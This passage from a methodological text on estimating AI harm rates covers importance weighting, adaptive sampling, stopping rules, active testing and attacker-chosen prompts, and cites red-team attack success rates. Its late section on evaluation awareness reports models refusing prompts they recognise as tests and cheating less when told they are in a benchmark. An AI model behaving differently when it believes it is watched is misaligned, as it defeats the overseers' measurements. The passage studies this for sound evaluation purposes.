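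For proposals fixed in advance, this average is the mixture weighting described earlier and the estimate is unbiased, but adaptive proposals make it biased. In the example with types A and B, suppose the first draw gives A. The average probability of A over the two proposals is then 0.65, so each A gets a weight of 0.5/0.65 = 0.77. The expected number of A draws is 1.8, and the estimate averages 1.8 × 0.77/2 = 0.69. If the first draw gives B, the weight stays at 1 and the estimate averages 0.5/2 = 0.25. The overall average is 0.47 instead of 0.50. The bias arises because finding harm on the first draw makes the team sample more of A, which lowers the weight of the harm it has already found.

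The bias is usually small in larger samples. In the running example, suppose the team draws 1,500 prompts split equally among the strata, then another 1,500, of which 25% are ordinary prompts and the rest are divided among the special strata in proportion to the harmful outputs each has produced. Recomputing the weights makes the estimated rate of cyber help about 0.9% too low on average, compared with a random error of about 27%.

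Accepting this bias can be worthwhile. Cornuet and colleagues compared recomputed weights with the original ones on a banana-shaped target distribution in 5, 10 and 20 dimensions, with 200,000 draws per run. Recomputing lowered the mean squared error for all 18 quantities they reported, in one case to about a quarter, although they made only ten runs of each. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased and could not prove that it converges in general.

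Marin, Pudlo and Sedki (2014), in *Consistency of the Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling*, prove that a modified version of the method converges. This version chooses each new proposal using only the latest round, with its original weights, and recomputes the weights once, at the end. The rounds must also grow fast enough for the sum of 1/N_t to stay finite, where N_t is the size of round t. Rounds of 100, 200, 300 and so on grow too slowly, but rounds of 100, 400, 900 and 1,600 follow a suitable pattern and total 3,000 responses. The theorem applies as the number of rounds goes to infinity, so it does not give the size of the bias after four.

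A team that needs an exactly unbiased estimate can tune the proposals on a separate series of draws, as Cornuet and colleagues suggest, and recompute weights only within the main series. Or it can keep the original weights, which takes less computation. With 30 rounds of 100 prompts, recomputing the weights means calculating the probability of all 3,000 prompts under each of the 30 proposals, which is 90,000 probabilities instead of 3,000.

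### Combining rounds of different quality

If the proposals improve over time, later rounds should get more weight in the final average. The best unbiased combination weights each round by one divided by its variance. But the true variances are unknown, and using estimates instead adds a bias that is particularly bad for rare harms.

Suppose two rounds of 100 direct draws find 2 and 6 harmful outputs. The plain average is 4%. If each round is instead weighted by the inverse of its estimated variance, which is proportional to 0.02 × 0.98 in the first and 0.06 × 0.94 in the second, the first round gets almost three times the weight and the combined estimate falls to 3.0%. The two rounds may have been equally precise, but for rare events a low estimate nearly always comes with a low estimated variance. Owen and Zhou warn that the resulting downward bias is especially undesirable when the rare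 event is harmful.

The problem gets worse when a round contains no cases of a harm. Suppose the team in the running example splits its budget into ten rounds of 300 prompts with equal strata. There is a 21% chance that at least one round contains no cyber help. Such a round has an estimated variance of zero, so it gets all the weight and the combined estimate is zero. When every round contains some cyber help, the estimate is still about 22% too low on average. Overall, the bias is about −38%.

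Owen and Zhou instead recommend fixed weights, with round k weighted in proportion to √k. With ten rounds of equal size, the first counts for 4.5% of the estimate and the last for 14.1%. Because the weights don't depend on the results, the estimate is unbiased, and the same weights work for every harm. The sum of the rounds' estimated variances, each multiplied by its squared weight, is also an unbiased estimate of the total variance.

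If the variance of round k is proportional to k^(−y), for any unknown y from 0 (no improvement) to 1, the rule gives a combined variance at most 9/8 of the best possible. This holds for any number of rounds, and weighting rounds by any other power of k does not give a better worst case. With ten rounds and no improvement, the rule increases the variance by 9% and the standard error by about 4%.

The square-root rule does badly when the sampler improves suddenly. Owen and Zhou give the example of three rounds with a variance of 1 followed by ten with a variance of 0.01, where the rule's variance is 6.37 times the best possible. A red team might see this pattern if, in the fourth round, it discovers a much better way to find harmful prompts. Giving the first three rounds zero weight would bring the variance to within about 3% of the optimum, but the team has to decide this before seeing the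 results.

### Stopping at a convenient moment

Suppose a red team tests prompts from the target distribution until it finds the first harmful output, on trial T, and reports a rate of 1/T. If the true rate is 0.10, one run in ten stops on the first trial and reports 100%. These runs alone contribute 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 to the average report, which already equals the true rate, and all the other runs add to it. The full average is

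p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p) = 0.10 × 2.303 / 0.90 = 0.256

The relative overestimate grows as harm gets rarer. A true rate of 1% is estimated at 4.7% on average, and the running example's rate of 51 per 100,000 is estimated at about 390 per 100,000.

The conditional-mean proof fails here because the number of draws depends on the results. Averaging each run's ratio gives a short run as much influence as a long one. A developer with many such runs can instead divide the total harmful outputs by the total trials. This estimate is consistent because, on average, a run has 1 harmful output in 10 trials, which is the right ratio.

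For a single run, the team can remove the bias by continuing until the second harmful output, discarding that last trial, and reporting 1/(T − 1), where T is the number of trials including the discarded one. The probability of stopping on trial t is (t − 1)p²(1 − p)^(t−2), so dividing by t − 1 and summing over t gives exactly p. The fractions of the other harms among the same T − 1 trials are also unbiased. This rule requires independent trials from an unchanging distribution and an open-ended budget. At the running example's rate, the average run would take about 3,900 trials.

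Less obvious stopping rules also cause bias. If the true rate is 1%, a team that tests 100 prompts finds nothing 37% of the time. If it tests another 100 only when it has found nothing, the overall fraction it reports will average 1.18%. The average is 0.82% if it instead tests another 100 only when it has found something.

When an adaptive sampler sends more prompts to a stratum that has produced harm, the raw fraction of harmful outputs within that stratum is too low on average, even though the prompts within it follow the target distribution. The team can avoid this bias by keeping the original weight of each draw. Alternatively, it can test every stratum in every round, calculate a separate estimate for each round, and combine the estimates with fixed weights.

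### Dropping rounds after seeing them

Leaving out rounds with no harmful responses, which can look like failed attacks, makes the estimated harm rate too high. Suppose the team in the running example runs 30 rounds of 100 prompts with equal strata and leaves out the rounds with no cyber help. This removes about 28% of rounds, and the average of the rest is 40% too high.

Dropping rounds with surprisingly high estimates is just as harmful. With equal strata, one harmful response to an ordinary prompt has 97 times the weight of one to a hacking prompt, so it looks like an outlier. But ordinary prompts contribute to the estimate through these rare responses, so dropping the rounds that contain them biases the estimate about as much as never testing ordinary prompts.

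A cut-off that the team fixes beforehand is safe. For example, Thijssen and Kappen suggest always dropping the first half of the rounds when early proposals are likely to be poor. They also consider choosing the cut-off that maximises the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted draws that would give about the same precision. Because this choice depends on the sample, their proof of convergence no longer applies.

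A team that runs a pilot can include it in the final estimate. Suppose it spends 600 responses on a pilot with equal strata and 2,400 on the design that minimises the sum of variances. Using only the second part gives a relative standard error of 27.7%. Combining both parts with their original weights, in fixed proportions of 20% and 80%, lowers it to 25.3%. The estimate remains unbiased even if the pilot influenced the second design. The team needs a fresh sample only if it uses the pilot in a way that breaks the proof, such as recomputing the pilot's weights or choosing whether to include it.

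### Intervals that allow stopping at any time

Fixing the sample size in advance can be wasteful. If the first 1,000 responses already show that a rate is far above the release threshold, there is little reason to test 2,000 more. But a team can't use an ordinary 95% confidence interval to decide when to stop, because the interval is valid only at a single sample size chosen beforehand. If the team computes the interval at ten equally spaced points during the test, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses the true value.

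A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each draw, that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size simultaneously. The team can therefore stop whenever it likes and use the current interval. One way to construct such a sequence is to place imaginary bets against each candidate rate m:

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Before each draw, choose a number λ using only the history. After the draw, multiply the stake by 1 + λ(Y_t − m). The team must choose λ so that the stake can't become negative.
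3. Reject m if the stake ever reaches 20. The rates that remain form the interval.

If m is the true rate, Y_t − m averages zero given the history, by the same proof as before. The stake therefore averages 1 at all times, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This bound holds even if the proposal changes between draws.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues develop confidence sequences for weighted data. These allow the proposal to change and don't require a known upper limit on the weights. Their example is a medical trial that gives a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5, but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Most weights are 5, so an interval based on the observed variance can be much narrower than one based on the largest possible weight of 1,000.

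Large weights are still a disadvantage when a test finds no harm. After 3,000 direct draws without a harmful output, the 95% upper limit can be as low as 0.10%. With equal strata, no valid method that relies only on the range of the weighted results can give a limit below 0.39%, because the largest weight is 3.88. The limit is higher because the team has tested only about 750 ordinary prompts, and all the harm might come from prompts of that kind. A design that gives precise estimates of a harm the team expects to find can therefore be a poor way to show that a harm is rare.

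Combining separate intervals for each stratum also gives a wider interval for the overall rate than pooling does. Hait compares one pooled sequence for the overall rate with a separate sequence for each stratum, added up afterwards. With J equally common strata of similar difficulty, the combined interval is at least √J times as wide as the pooled one. With four strata, it is at least twice as wide and needs roughly four times as many draws to reach the same conclusion. Separate sequences make sense if the developer needs to report each stratum or might change the target shares later. If the developer knows the possible target distributions beforehand, such as consumer and business traffic, it can run a pooled sequence for each one on the same draws, with different weights.

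A confidence sequence makes the interval valid but doesn't remove the bias from the estimate when the team stops. If the team stops because the estimated rate has just risen, that estimate will tend to be too high. This may not matter for a release decision, since the developer can compare its threshold with the interval. To keep the chance of any error across three harms at 5%, the team must allow a smaller chance of error for each, for instance by raising the limit in the third step from 20 to 60.

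### Drawing from a fixed pool

Sometimes the responses already exist, and labelling them is the main expense. A team might have 100,000 stored responses and enough money for experts to label 500. Labelling the same response twice would waste money, so the team draws without replacement, using a cheap model to pick responses that seem likely to be harmful. This is called active testing.

The usual importance weights fail here because the proposal can't cover responses that the team has already drawn. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, repair the proof by adding the known results back. Let N be the size of the pool and q_m the probability with which the team picked its m-th response from those remaining. The quantity

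h_m / (N q_m) + (sum of the earlier results) / N

has the right average, since the first part averages the harm among the remaining responses divided by N, and the second part supplies the rest. Averaging this quantity over M draws is unbiased but gives early draws too much influence. Farquhar and colleagues correct this with a different fixed combination, the levelled unbiased risk estimator. It averages v_m h_m over the M draws, with

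v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1 / ((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1]

If the team picks uniformly, or labels the whole pool, every v_m equals 1.

Suppose a pool has four responses, one of them harmful, and the budget covers two labels. The low-compute model gives the harmful response a 70% chance of being picked first and each of the others 10%. If the harmful response isn't picked first, its chance of being picked second rises to 0.7/0.9 = 78%.

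| Method | Average estimate (true rate 0.25) |
|---|---|
| Fraction of labelled responses that are harmful | 0.467 |
| Usual importance weights | 0.163 |
| Levelled estimator | 0.250 |

As with ordinary importance weights, the same set of weights works for every harm. Every remaining response must have a positive chance of selection, or the estimate misses any harm among the excluded ones. Farquhar and colleagues note that a method that normally picks the top-scoring item can meet this condition by picking uniformly at random a small share of the time.

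*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) applied the estimator to language models, using a low-compute surrogate model to predict where the tested model was likely to be wrong. Berrada and colleagues gave the surrogate a small number of labelled examples in its prompt and then left it unchanged, whereas earlier versions of the method retrained it after every few labels. The tasks were text classification, such as recognising positive film reviews or hate speech, with up to 400 labels. Compared with uniform sampling, the method reduced the squared error by 32% in the median case, and a surrogate with 7 billion parameters was good enough to test a model with 70 billion.

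In one case the method did poorly because some labels were wrong. The task was to classify film reviews, and the surrogate and the tested model both had 70 billion parameters. Berrada and colleagues checked the 45 reviews whose recorded labels had the lowest probability under the tested model, and found that 75% were mislabelled. Removing the 136 reviews with the least probable labels, about two thirds of them mislabelled, solved the problem. Labelling mistakes could spoil a red team's estimates in the same way.

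The gains did not carry over to generated text. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted the levelled estimator to models that write out full answers. They tried two measures of the surrogate's uncertainty, one based on the wording of its answers and one on their meaning. With 100 labels, neither version beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights. If the surrogate is confident about a question that the tested model gets wrong, that question is unlikely to be selected but has a large weight when it is. In a pool of 10,000 with 100 labels, for example, an item with a twentieth of the average chance of selection has a weight of about 20, so one such error adds about 0.2 to the estimated error rate.

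Their alternative is to use the surrogate only to form strata. It answers each question ten times, and the method measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Questions with no disagreement form one stratum, and the rest are split into four strata of equal size. Each stratum's number of labels is proportional to

N_h × (√(c_h(1 − c_h)) + 0.75)

where N_h is the number of questions in the stratum and c_h is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. The square root stands in for the unknown standard deviation of the tested model's errors. Within each stratum, the method picks questions uniformly without replacement, then weights the stratum's error rate by its share of the pool. The estimate is unbiased however poor the surrogate is, because the numbers of labels are fixed before anyone sees a label and every stratum gets at least one.

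With 70 labels, this reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. To reach the same error, it needed 15% to 28% fewer labels:

| Benchmark | Tested model | Labels with uniform sampling | Labels with strata |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | Qwen-3.5 9B | 200 | 144 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | Qwen-3.5 4B | 340 | 266 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 |
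| MMBench (images and text) | Qwen-3-VL 4B | 80 | 68 |

On MMLU-Redux with a smaller surrogate, the average error was 83.7% of the error under uniform sampling. An ideal allocation based on the true standard deviations would have achieved 82.8% with the same strata, so a better allocation formula could hardly have helped, though better strata might have.

These benchmarks have answers that a program can check, and wrong answers are much more common than serious harms are in ordinary use. For rare harms, the formula would vary the sampling rate too little. Its square-root term is never more than 0.5, so the most heavily sampled stratum gets at most 1.25/0.75 = 1.67 times as many labels per item as the least sampled one. In the running example, the design with the smallest sum of variances samples special prompts about 40 times as densely as ordinary ones. A red team could keep fixed strata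 with uniform sampling inside them, but form the strata with a harm classifier and set the allocation with the square-root-of-risk rule.

If the team would rather label until the answer is clear, it can use confidence sequences, which also exist for fixed pools. *RiLACS* (2021) uses them for election audits, where officials draw ballots without replacement and confirm the result once the whole interval supports it. Shekhar and Xu (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, extend the approach to unequal selection probabilities and use predictions of each item's error as control variates. Accurate predictions make the intervals narrower, and the method phases out predictions that are unrelated to the errors.

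## When attackers choose the prompts

A red team can change its proposal as often as it likes without adding bias, as long as it knows the probability of drawing each prompt. Many attackers can't supply that probability, because people write attacks from experience and attack programs often try thousands of prompts and report only those that worked. The attacks they find still prove that a weakness exists, but estimating a harm rate from them takes extra steps and is sometimes impossible.

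### Which attackers have importance weights

The probability of a prompt is easiest to calculate when a program samples its prompts from a language model. The program logs the probability of every token, and the product of these is q(s), the probability of writing prompt s. This equals the probability of sending s only if the program sends everything it writes. If it writes ten drafts and sends the one that a classifier scores highest, or discards near-duplicates, the two probabilities no longer match.

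Many attack models also reason before they write. The true q(s) is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to s, which nobody can compute. The team can avoid this sum by weighting the reasoning z and the prompt together:

weight = p(s) r(z|s) / [q(z) q(s|z)]

Here r(z|s) can be any distribution over reasoning that the team can compute, such as that of a second model that predicts the reasoning behind a given prompt. For each prompt, the values of r sum to one, so they drop out of the average. A poor choice of r makes the weights more uneven but adds no bias, as long as the attack model can produce every line of reasoning that r allows.

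The numerator is often harder to calculate because nobody knows how likely users are to type a particular paragraph. One solution is to have the attacking program choose from a pool of logged prompts. In a pool of a million, each prompt has a target probability of one in a million, so a prompt that the program picks with probability 1 in 5,000 gets a weight of 0.005. Another solution is to define the target distribution as the output of a model trained to imitate users, but the harm rate then applies to the model's prompts, not to real users' prompts.

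A search that keeps only its best prompt has no usable weights. Suppose a search tries 20 random hacking prompts from the running example and passes on one that worked, if any did. With a 5% chance of harm per try, 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64% of searches succeed. A team that treats the surviving prompts as ordinary draws from the hacking stratum will overestimate the rate of dangerous cyber help by a factor of about 13. A prompt's chance of surviving depends on the other 19 prompts and on the model's answers to all 20, which a list of survivors doesn't include.

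The problem disappears if the team keeps all 20 results. This works even when later prompts build on earlier ones, as long as the program picks each prompt at random with a known probability. A search that always takes the highest-scoring change to its prompt doesn't meet this condition.

When a person writes the prompts, q(s) is not well defined. Testers can't state the probability that they would write a particular message, and repeating the session wouldn't reveal it, because they remember the first one. The team can randomise what it gives each tester, such as a topic or a logged conversation to continue. It then knows the probability of each assignment, but not of the words the tester adds.

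### The same problem in software fuzzing

Software testers met this problem earlier in fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes and security holes. A blackbox fuzzer generates inputs without using earlier results, while a greybox fuzzer tracks which parts of the code each input reaches, then keeps and mutates the inputs that reach new code, much as a red team builds on prompts that partly worked.

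*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studies "adaptive bias", in which the probability of discovering a given error rises during the campaign. Because of this bias, estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the remaining risk. If an engineer stops when the estimate looks acceptable, a campaign orders of magnitude longer might be needed to reach that level of risk.

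This bias is the opposite of the one in the 20-prompt search because the quantity being estimated is different. A search's successes overstate harm in ordinary use because the search is designed to find harm, but its early results understate what it will find later because it is still improving. A red team whose attack program finds nothing in its first 1,000 attempts therefore can't assume that it will find nothing in the next 1,000.

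The bias may fade once a fuzzer has little left to learn, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Böhme's *STADS* (2018), which treats fuzzing like counting species in ecology, reports ten campaigns of 100 hours on each of six programs. After one minute, the estimate of one program's total execution paths was about seven times too high. The bias fell to within 10% after 12 hours for four programs and after 48 hours for the other two. However, the study took each campaign's own estimate at 100 hours as the truth, so the measured bias had to be zero by then. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) set out a better test, using artificial programs with known answers. They note that the bias might also level off or grow again.

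*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests borrowing a correction from ecology, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each finding by the probability that the survey would include it. This is also importance weighting, so a red team can't use it without those probabilities.

### Conversations of several turns

When an attack takes several messages, the weight is a product. Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the user's or attacker's messages, and let the history at each turn be everything written before it. The probability of the whole conversation multiplies the probability of each message by the probability of each reply. As with single prompts, the tested model's own probabilities cancel:

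weight = [p(a₁) / q(a₁)] × [p(a₂ | history) / q(a₂ | history)] × …

The attacker can react to every reply. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) uses the same factorisation to test autonomous systems at NASA. Its other party is a random environment, and the probability of a run is the product of the environment's probabilities at each time step.

If harm means at least one harmful reply, the team can stop multiplying ratios at the first harmful reply. Later ratios average 1 given the history up to that point, so including them would only add noise. The user's decision to end the conversation also counts as a message and needs a probability under both distributions.

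The product becomes unstable quickly. If the logarithm of the weight follows a bell curve with variance v, the average squared weight is e^v, because the weights must average 1. For a quantity unrelated to the weights, it then takes e^v weighted draws to match the precision of one direct draw. Suppose each of ten turns independently contributes a variance of 1. Then v is 10, and it takes about 22,000 weighted conversations to match one drawn directly. The typical conversation has a weight of about 0.007, while roughly 1 conversation in 1,300 accounts for half of the total weight.

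Restricting the attacker to a few tactics with known frequencies makes the weights easier to control. Suppose that at each turn users either escalate, with probability 10%, or carry on normally, and that the same program writes the text of each move under both distributions, so that only the choice of move matters. This table gives the number of test conversations worth one direct draw:

| Chance that the test attacker escalates at each turn | After 5 turns | After 10 turns |
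|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 12 | 141 |
| 70% | 147 | 21,700 |

Tripling the users' rate of escalation is practical over ten turns, but raising it sevenfold is not. These figures fit a harm that can arise in any conversation. They are too pessimistic for a harm that almost always follows repeated escalation, because conversations with repeated escalation all have small weights. The team can also let the attacker steer only one or two turns and leave the rest to a simulated user, or add a safe component by letting the simulated user run some whole conversations.

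### Prompts that the attacker never tries

Experienced attackers go where they expect success. In the running example, that would mean the hacking stratum for cyber help. Skipping ordinary prompts costs little at their original risk, but if they led to cyber help with probability 0.0005 instead of 0.00001, the true rate would be

0.01 × 0.05 + 0.97 × 0.0005 = 0.000985

If the sample included no prompts from the ordinary stratum, the estimate would still be about 0.0005, barely half the true rate. With 3,000 hacking prompts, the team would expect 150 harmful outputs and report a 95% interval of roughly 0.00042 to 0.00058. More prompts from the same attacker would narrow this interval without correcting the bias.

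If the weights are correct for the prompts that the attacker can produce, this error can only bias the estimate downward. The estimate is unbiased for the part of the harm rate that comes from those prompts, and the part from all other prompts can't be negative. The team can therefore report the result as an estimate of a lower limit on the harm rate, but not an upper limit.

### Why estimated ratios don't solve the problem

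If the selection probabilities are unknown, the team might try to estimate the importance weights from examples. It mixes equal numbers of user prompts and attack prompts and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If c(s) is the probability that prompt s came from a user, Bayes' rule gives

p(s) / q(s) = c(s) / (1 − c(s))

This needs no logged probabilities and works even for prompts written by people. But with an estimated weight in place of the true one, the average of the harm estimate becomes

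Σ p(s) θ(s) × [estimated weight / true weight]

where θ(s) is again the probability that prompt s leads to harm. If the classifier overstates the weights of harmful prompts by 30%, the harm rate comes out 30% too high however many prompts the team tests.

Small classifier errors can have large effects. Suppose that half of the attacker's prompts are about hacking, compared with 1% of users' prompts. The correct c for a typical hacking prompt is 0.0196, which gives a weight of 0.02. If the classifier gives 0.03 instead, the weight becomes 0.031 and the estimated rate of cyber help is 55% too high. The classifier is also likely to be least reliable for these prompts, because few of its examples from users resemble attacks. It cannot assign any weight to prompts that the attacker never wrote.

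Estimating only the target probability is much safer. If the team knows q(s) and replaces p(s) with its share in an independent random sample of user traffic, the estimated harm rate remains unbiased, because the share is right on average and enters the formula only as a multiplier. The selection probability q(s) is in the denominator, so overestimates and underestimates of it don't cancel out. A guess that is 50% too low doubles the weight, while one that is 50% too high reduces it by a third. If both are equally likely, the estimated harm rate is 33% too high on average.

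### Learning from the attack and drawing afresh

The attacker's findings can still guide a new sample with known weights. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato and colleagues, 2018) used this approach to estimate how often agents trained by trial and error fail in simulations, including a driving simulation. It used weaker versions of the agent, which fail more often, to learn where failures were likely, then drew new situations to test the agent itself. As long as every possible failure has some chance of being drawn, errors in what was learned from the weaker versions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Lipkis and Agogino likewise learn a policy that causes failures, turn it into a random environment and sample from that.

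A red team with a log of user prompts can do this without knowing the probability of any single prompt:

1. Train a classifier on the attacker's finds to give every prompt a risk score g(s) between 0.01 and 1.
2. Draw prompts at random from the log and keep each one with probability g(s).
3. Send the prompts it kept to the model, and weight each harmful result by Z/g(s), where Z is the average score over the log.

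The proposal is p(s)g(s)/Z, so p(s) cancels from the weight. The team can compute Z exactly by scoring the whole log. Otherwise, it can estimate Z from separate draws, as Uesato and colleagues did with the equivalent constant. Estimating Z this way adds no bias because Z only multiplies the result.

In the running example with its original risks, suppose the classifier scores hacking prompts as 1 and all others as 0.01. The team has to score about 150,000 logged prompts to keep 3,000, about half of them hacking prompts. The relative standard error for cyber help is 19.3%, close to the 18.9% from the best design for that harm alone. But the self-harm estimate from the same sample has an error of 114%, worse than the 81% from direct sampling, because the classifier has learned to discard distress prompts. If the team trains the classifier on finds for all three harms and it scores all special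 prompts as 1, the error is 27.3% for each harm.

The minimum score of 0.01 matters as much as the classifier's training, because without it the new sample would miss the same kinds of prompts that the attacker missed. Attack tricks that users never write, such as strings of random symbols, add nothing to a harm rate for ordinary use, and training on them may do little to help the classifier score prompts in the log.

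### Reserving part of the budget

A simpler protection is to reserve part of the budget for prompts drawn directly from the target distribution. If the attacker's selection probabilities are known, the two parts can be pooled as a sample from a mixture, and the reserved part keeps the importance weights bounded. Otherwise, only the reserved part can be used to estimate the harm rate, and the attacks provide only examples.

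The reserve makes the estimate unbiased, but the estimate is often still too low. If the team draws 10% of its 3,000 prompts from the target distribution and the rest from the hacking stratum, in the version where ordinary prompts have a risk of 0.0005, the weighted estimate averages 0.000985, the true rate. But in 86% of repetitions no ordinary prompt leads to harm, and the team again reports about 0.0005. The relative standard error is 129%, compared with 58% if the team drew every prompt from the target distribution.

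Uesato and colleagues point out that running plain sampling alongside a cleverer method at most doubles the budget required. This is a good safeguard when nobody knows whether the attacker has found the main source of harm.

Testers outside the developer usually have no user traffic to sample from. OpenAI tested a possible substitute, WildChat, a public collection of conversations. It took about 100,000 of them, had five of its models rewrite the last reply, and compared the rates of bad behaviour with those in production. OpenAI cautions that people now use AI differently, so older conversations may not produce the same failures at the same rates. An estimate from such a sample can be unbiased for WildChat but wrong for current users.

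### Counting the failures already found

If attackers search a fixed pool of logged prompts, their finds can enter the estimate directly. The harm rate splits into two parts:

harm rate = Σ over known failing prompts of p(s) θ(s) + (share of all other prompts) × (harm rate among them)

Each prompt's target probability is one divided by the size of the pool, so it doesn't matter how the attackers found the failures. The team only has to finalize the list of known failures before it samples the rest.

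Suppose a pool contains a million prompts, of which 510 always lead to cyber help and the others never do. Estimating the rate of cyber help by direct sampling with 3,000 responses has a relative standard error of 81%. If attackers have already found 400 of the 510, those 400 contribute exactly 0.0004 to the rate. The team can then draw its 3,000 prompts from the rest of the pool to estimate the remaining 0.00011, which reduces the standard error to 38% of the total rate.

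Most prompts don't fail every time, so the team has to estimate θ(s) for each known prompt from new responses, leaving out the response that led to its discovery. Otherwise, a prompt with a 5% risk that was listed because it failed once would count as a certain failure, 20 times its true contribution.

Attacks written from scratch rarely match a logged prompt word for word, so their exact target probability is practically zero. But a successful attack may suggest a rule, such as "asks for working malware as part of a story". The team can run the rule over the log, measure the share of prompts it matches, and make the matching prompts a new stratum. It then estimates the stratum's risk from logged prompts, because the attacker's own prompts are probably more effective.

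### Making the attacker part of the definition

Sometimes evaluators want to know how often a particular attacker succeeds, rather than how often users encounter harm. They then estimate the probability that a stated attack procedure succeeds on a goal drawn from a stated distribution of goals. One trial is a complete attack on one goal, including all searching, retries and discarded prompts. The fraction of successful trials is an unbiased estimate without any weights, because the test distribution is the target distribution. The same method works with human testers if the team draws both testers and goals at random.

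For example, if an attacker succeeds on 30 of 200 independent goals, its estimated success rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 21%. The goals must not have been used to develop the attack, and the attacker should start each one in the same state. If it learns from one goal to the next, the fraction describes an attacker that is still learning, and the usual interval no longer applies.

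*How catastrophic is your LLM?* applies this idea to conversations with a framework called C3LLM. The framework links related prompts in a graph and defines several attackers as random procedures on it. The simplest attacker picks prompts independently, a more capable one follows the links, and the most capable chooses its next step according to how close it has come to a harmful query. Since every conversation is a draw from a stated distribution, the researchers can compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard exact interval for a proportion, for each attacker's success rate. In some cybercrime tests, the lower limit for DeepSeek-R1 was above 70%. That figure applies to these attackers on this graph, as scored by a judge model, and doesn't measure how often such conversations occur in ordinary use.

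An attacker's success rate may depend less on skill than it seems to. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison of 17 attack methods that allowed each about 50 attempts per goal. The best method had a success rate of 0.88 on Llama 2 7B. Sending the original requests 50 times, with the model set to answer very randomly, reached 0.83, though a different judge scored the responses. The goals were also poorly chosen, since only one of the ten requests used for banned political activities clearly broke the policy.

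Estimating attacker-specific rates also loses much of the advantage of a shared sample, because an attack aimed at extracting cyber help provides little information about self-harm. Each harm therefore needs its own goals. The loss is tolerable when attacks often succeed. For example, at a success rate of 15%, 1,000 goals per harm give a relative standard error of 7.5%.

To include such a rate in a harm rate for ordinary use, the team needs to know what share of conversations come from such attackers. If 1 conversation in 10,000 came from an attacker with a 15% success rate, these attacks would add 1.5 harmful conversations per 100,000. In practice this share is often a guess, and the result is no more reliable than the guess.

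### When the model recognises a test

Every formula so far assumes that the model answers a prompt in testing as it would in use. If it behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested, the weighted estimate converges to the harm rate under test conditions. Importance weights can't correct this, since they only adjust for how often each prompt occurs.

Suppose the model in the original running example recognises 80% of the hacking prompts as tests and always refuses those. The estimated rate of cyber help then averages 0.00011 instead of 0.00051, which is 78% too low, even if the team knows every probability exactly.

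Current models can often distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or deployment. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank them correctly between 76% and 89% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal states of all six models it examined also distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts.

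A model that recognises a test need not change its behaviour, and if it does, it can behave better or worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable production situations, so a harm rate estimated from those evaluations would be too high. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

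peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found the opposite bias in a test that tempts models to cheat. When the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it only went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single artificial environment, so it is weaker evidence than the six-model comparison. But it does show that a correction measured on one model may not suit its successor.

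Correcting a harm rate for test awareness requires knowing the direction and size of its effect, not just that it affects the model's choices. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's analysis of internal states linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gives little or no indication of the effect's direction or size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. It also cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

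Logged prompts reduce the risk that the model recognises a test, because they contain what real users wrote. If each prompt runs in a separate session, the model can't tell that the team has oversampled dangerous ones. Prompts from an attack program may be easier to recognise, which would make the bias greatest where the team is looking for harm. On measures of test awareness, the conversations that Williams and colleagues replayed looked much closer to real traffic than traditional evaluations did. Their summary, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating*, also reports that when a harm rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline of challenging prompts.

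A replayed conversation may still seem like a test, because an earlier model wrote the previous replies. Li and colleagues regenerated up to nine of the last messages in real conversations, and which model wrote the original replies still affected how test-like the conversations seemed. They didn't measure whether this changed the models' behaviour. A developer can check that directly after release by comparing the replay estimate with the same model's harm rate in production, at least for harms common enough to count in both.

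## How a judge model's errors change the estimated rates

The examples so far assume a judge that makes no mistakes. With a real judge model, the sample estimates how often the judge flags an output as harmful. For rare harms, this flag rate can be many times the actual harm rate.

### The flagged rate

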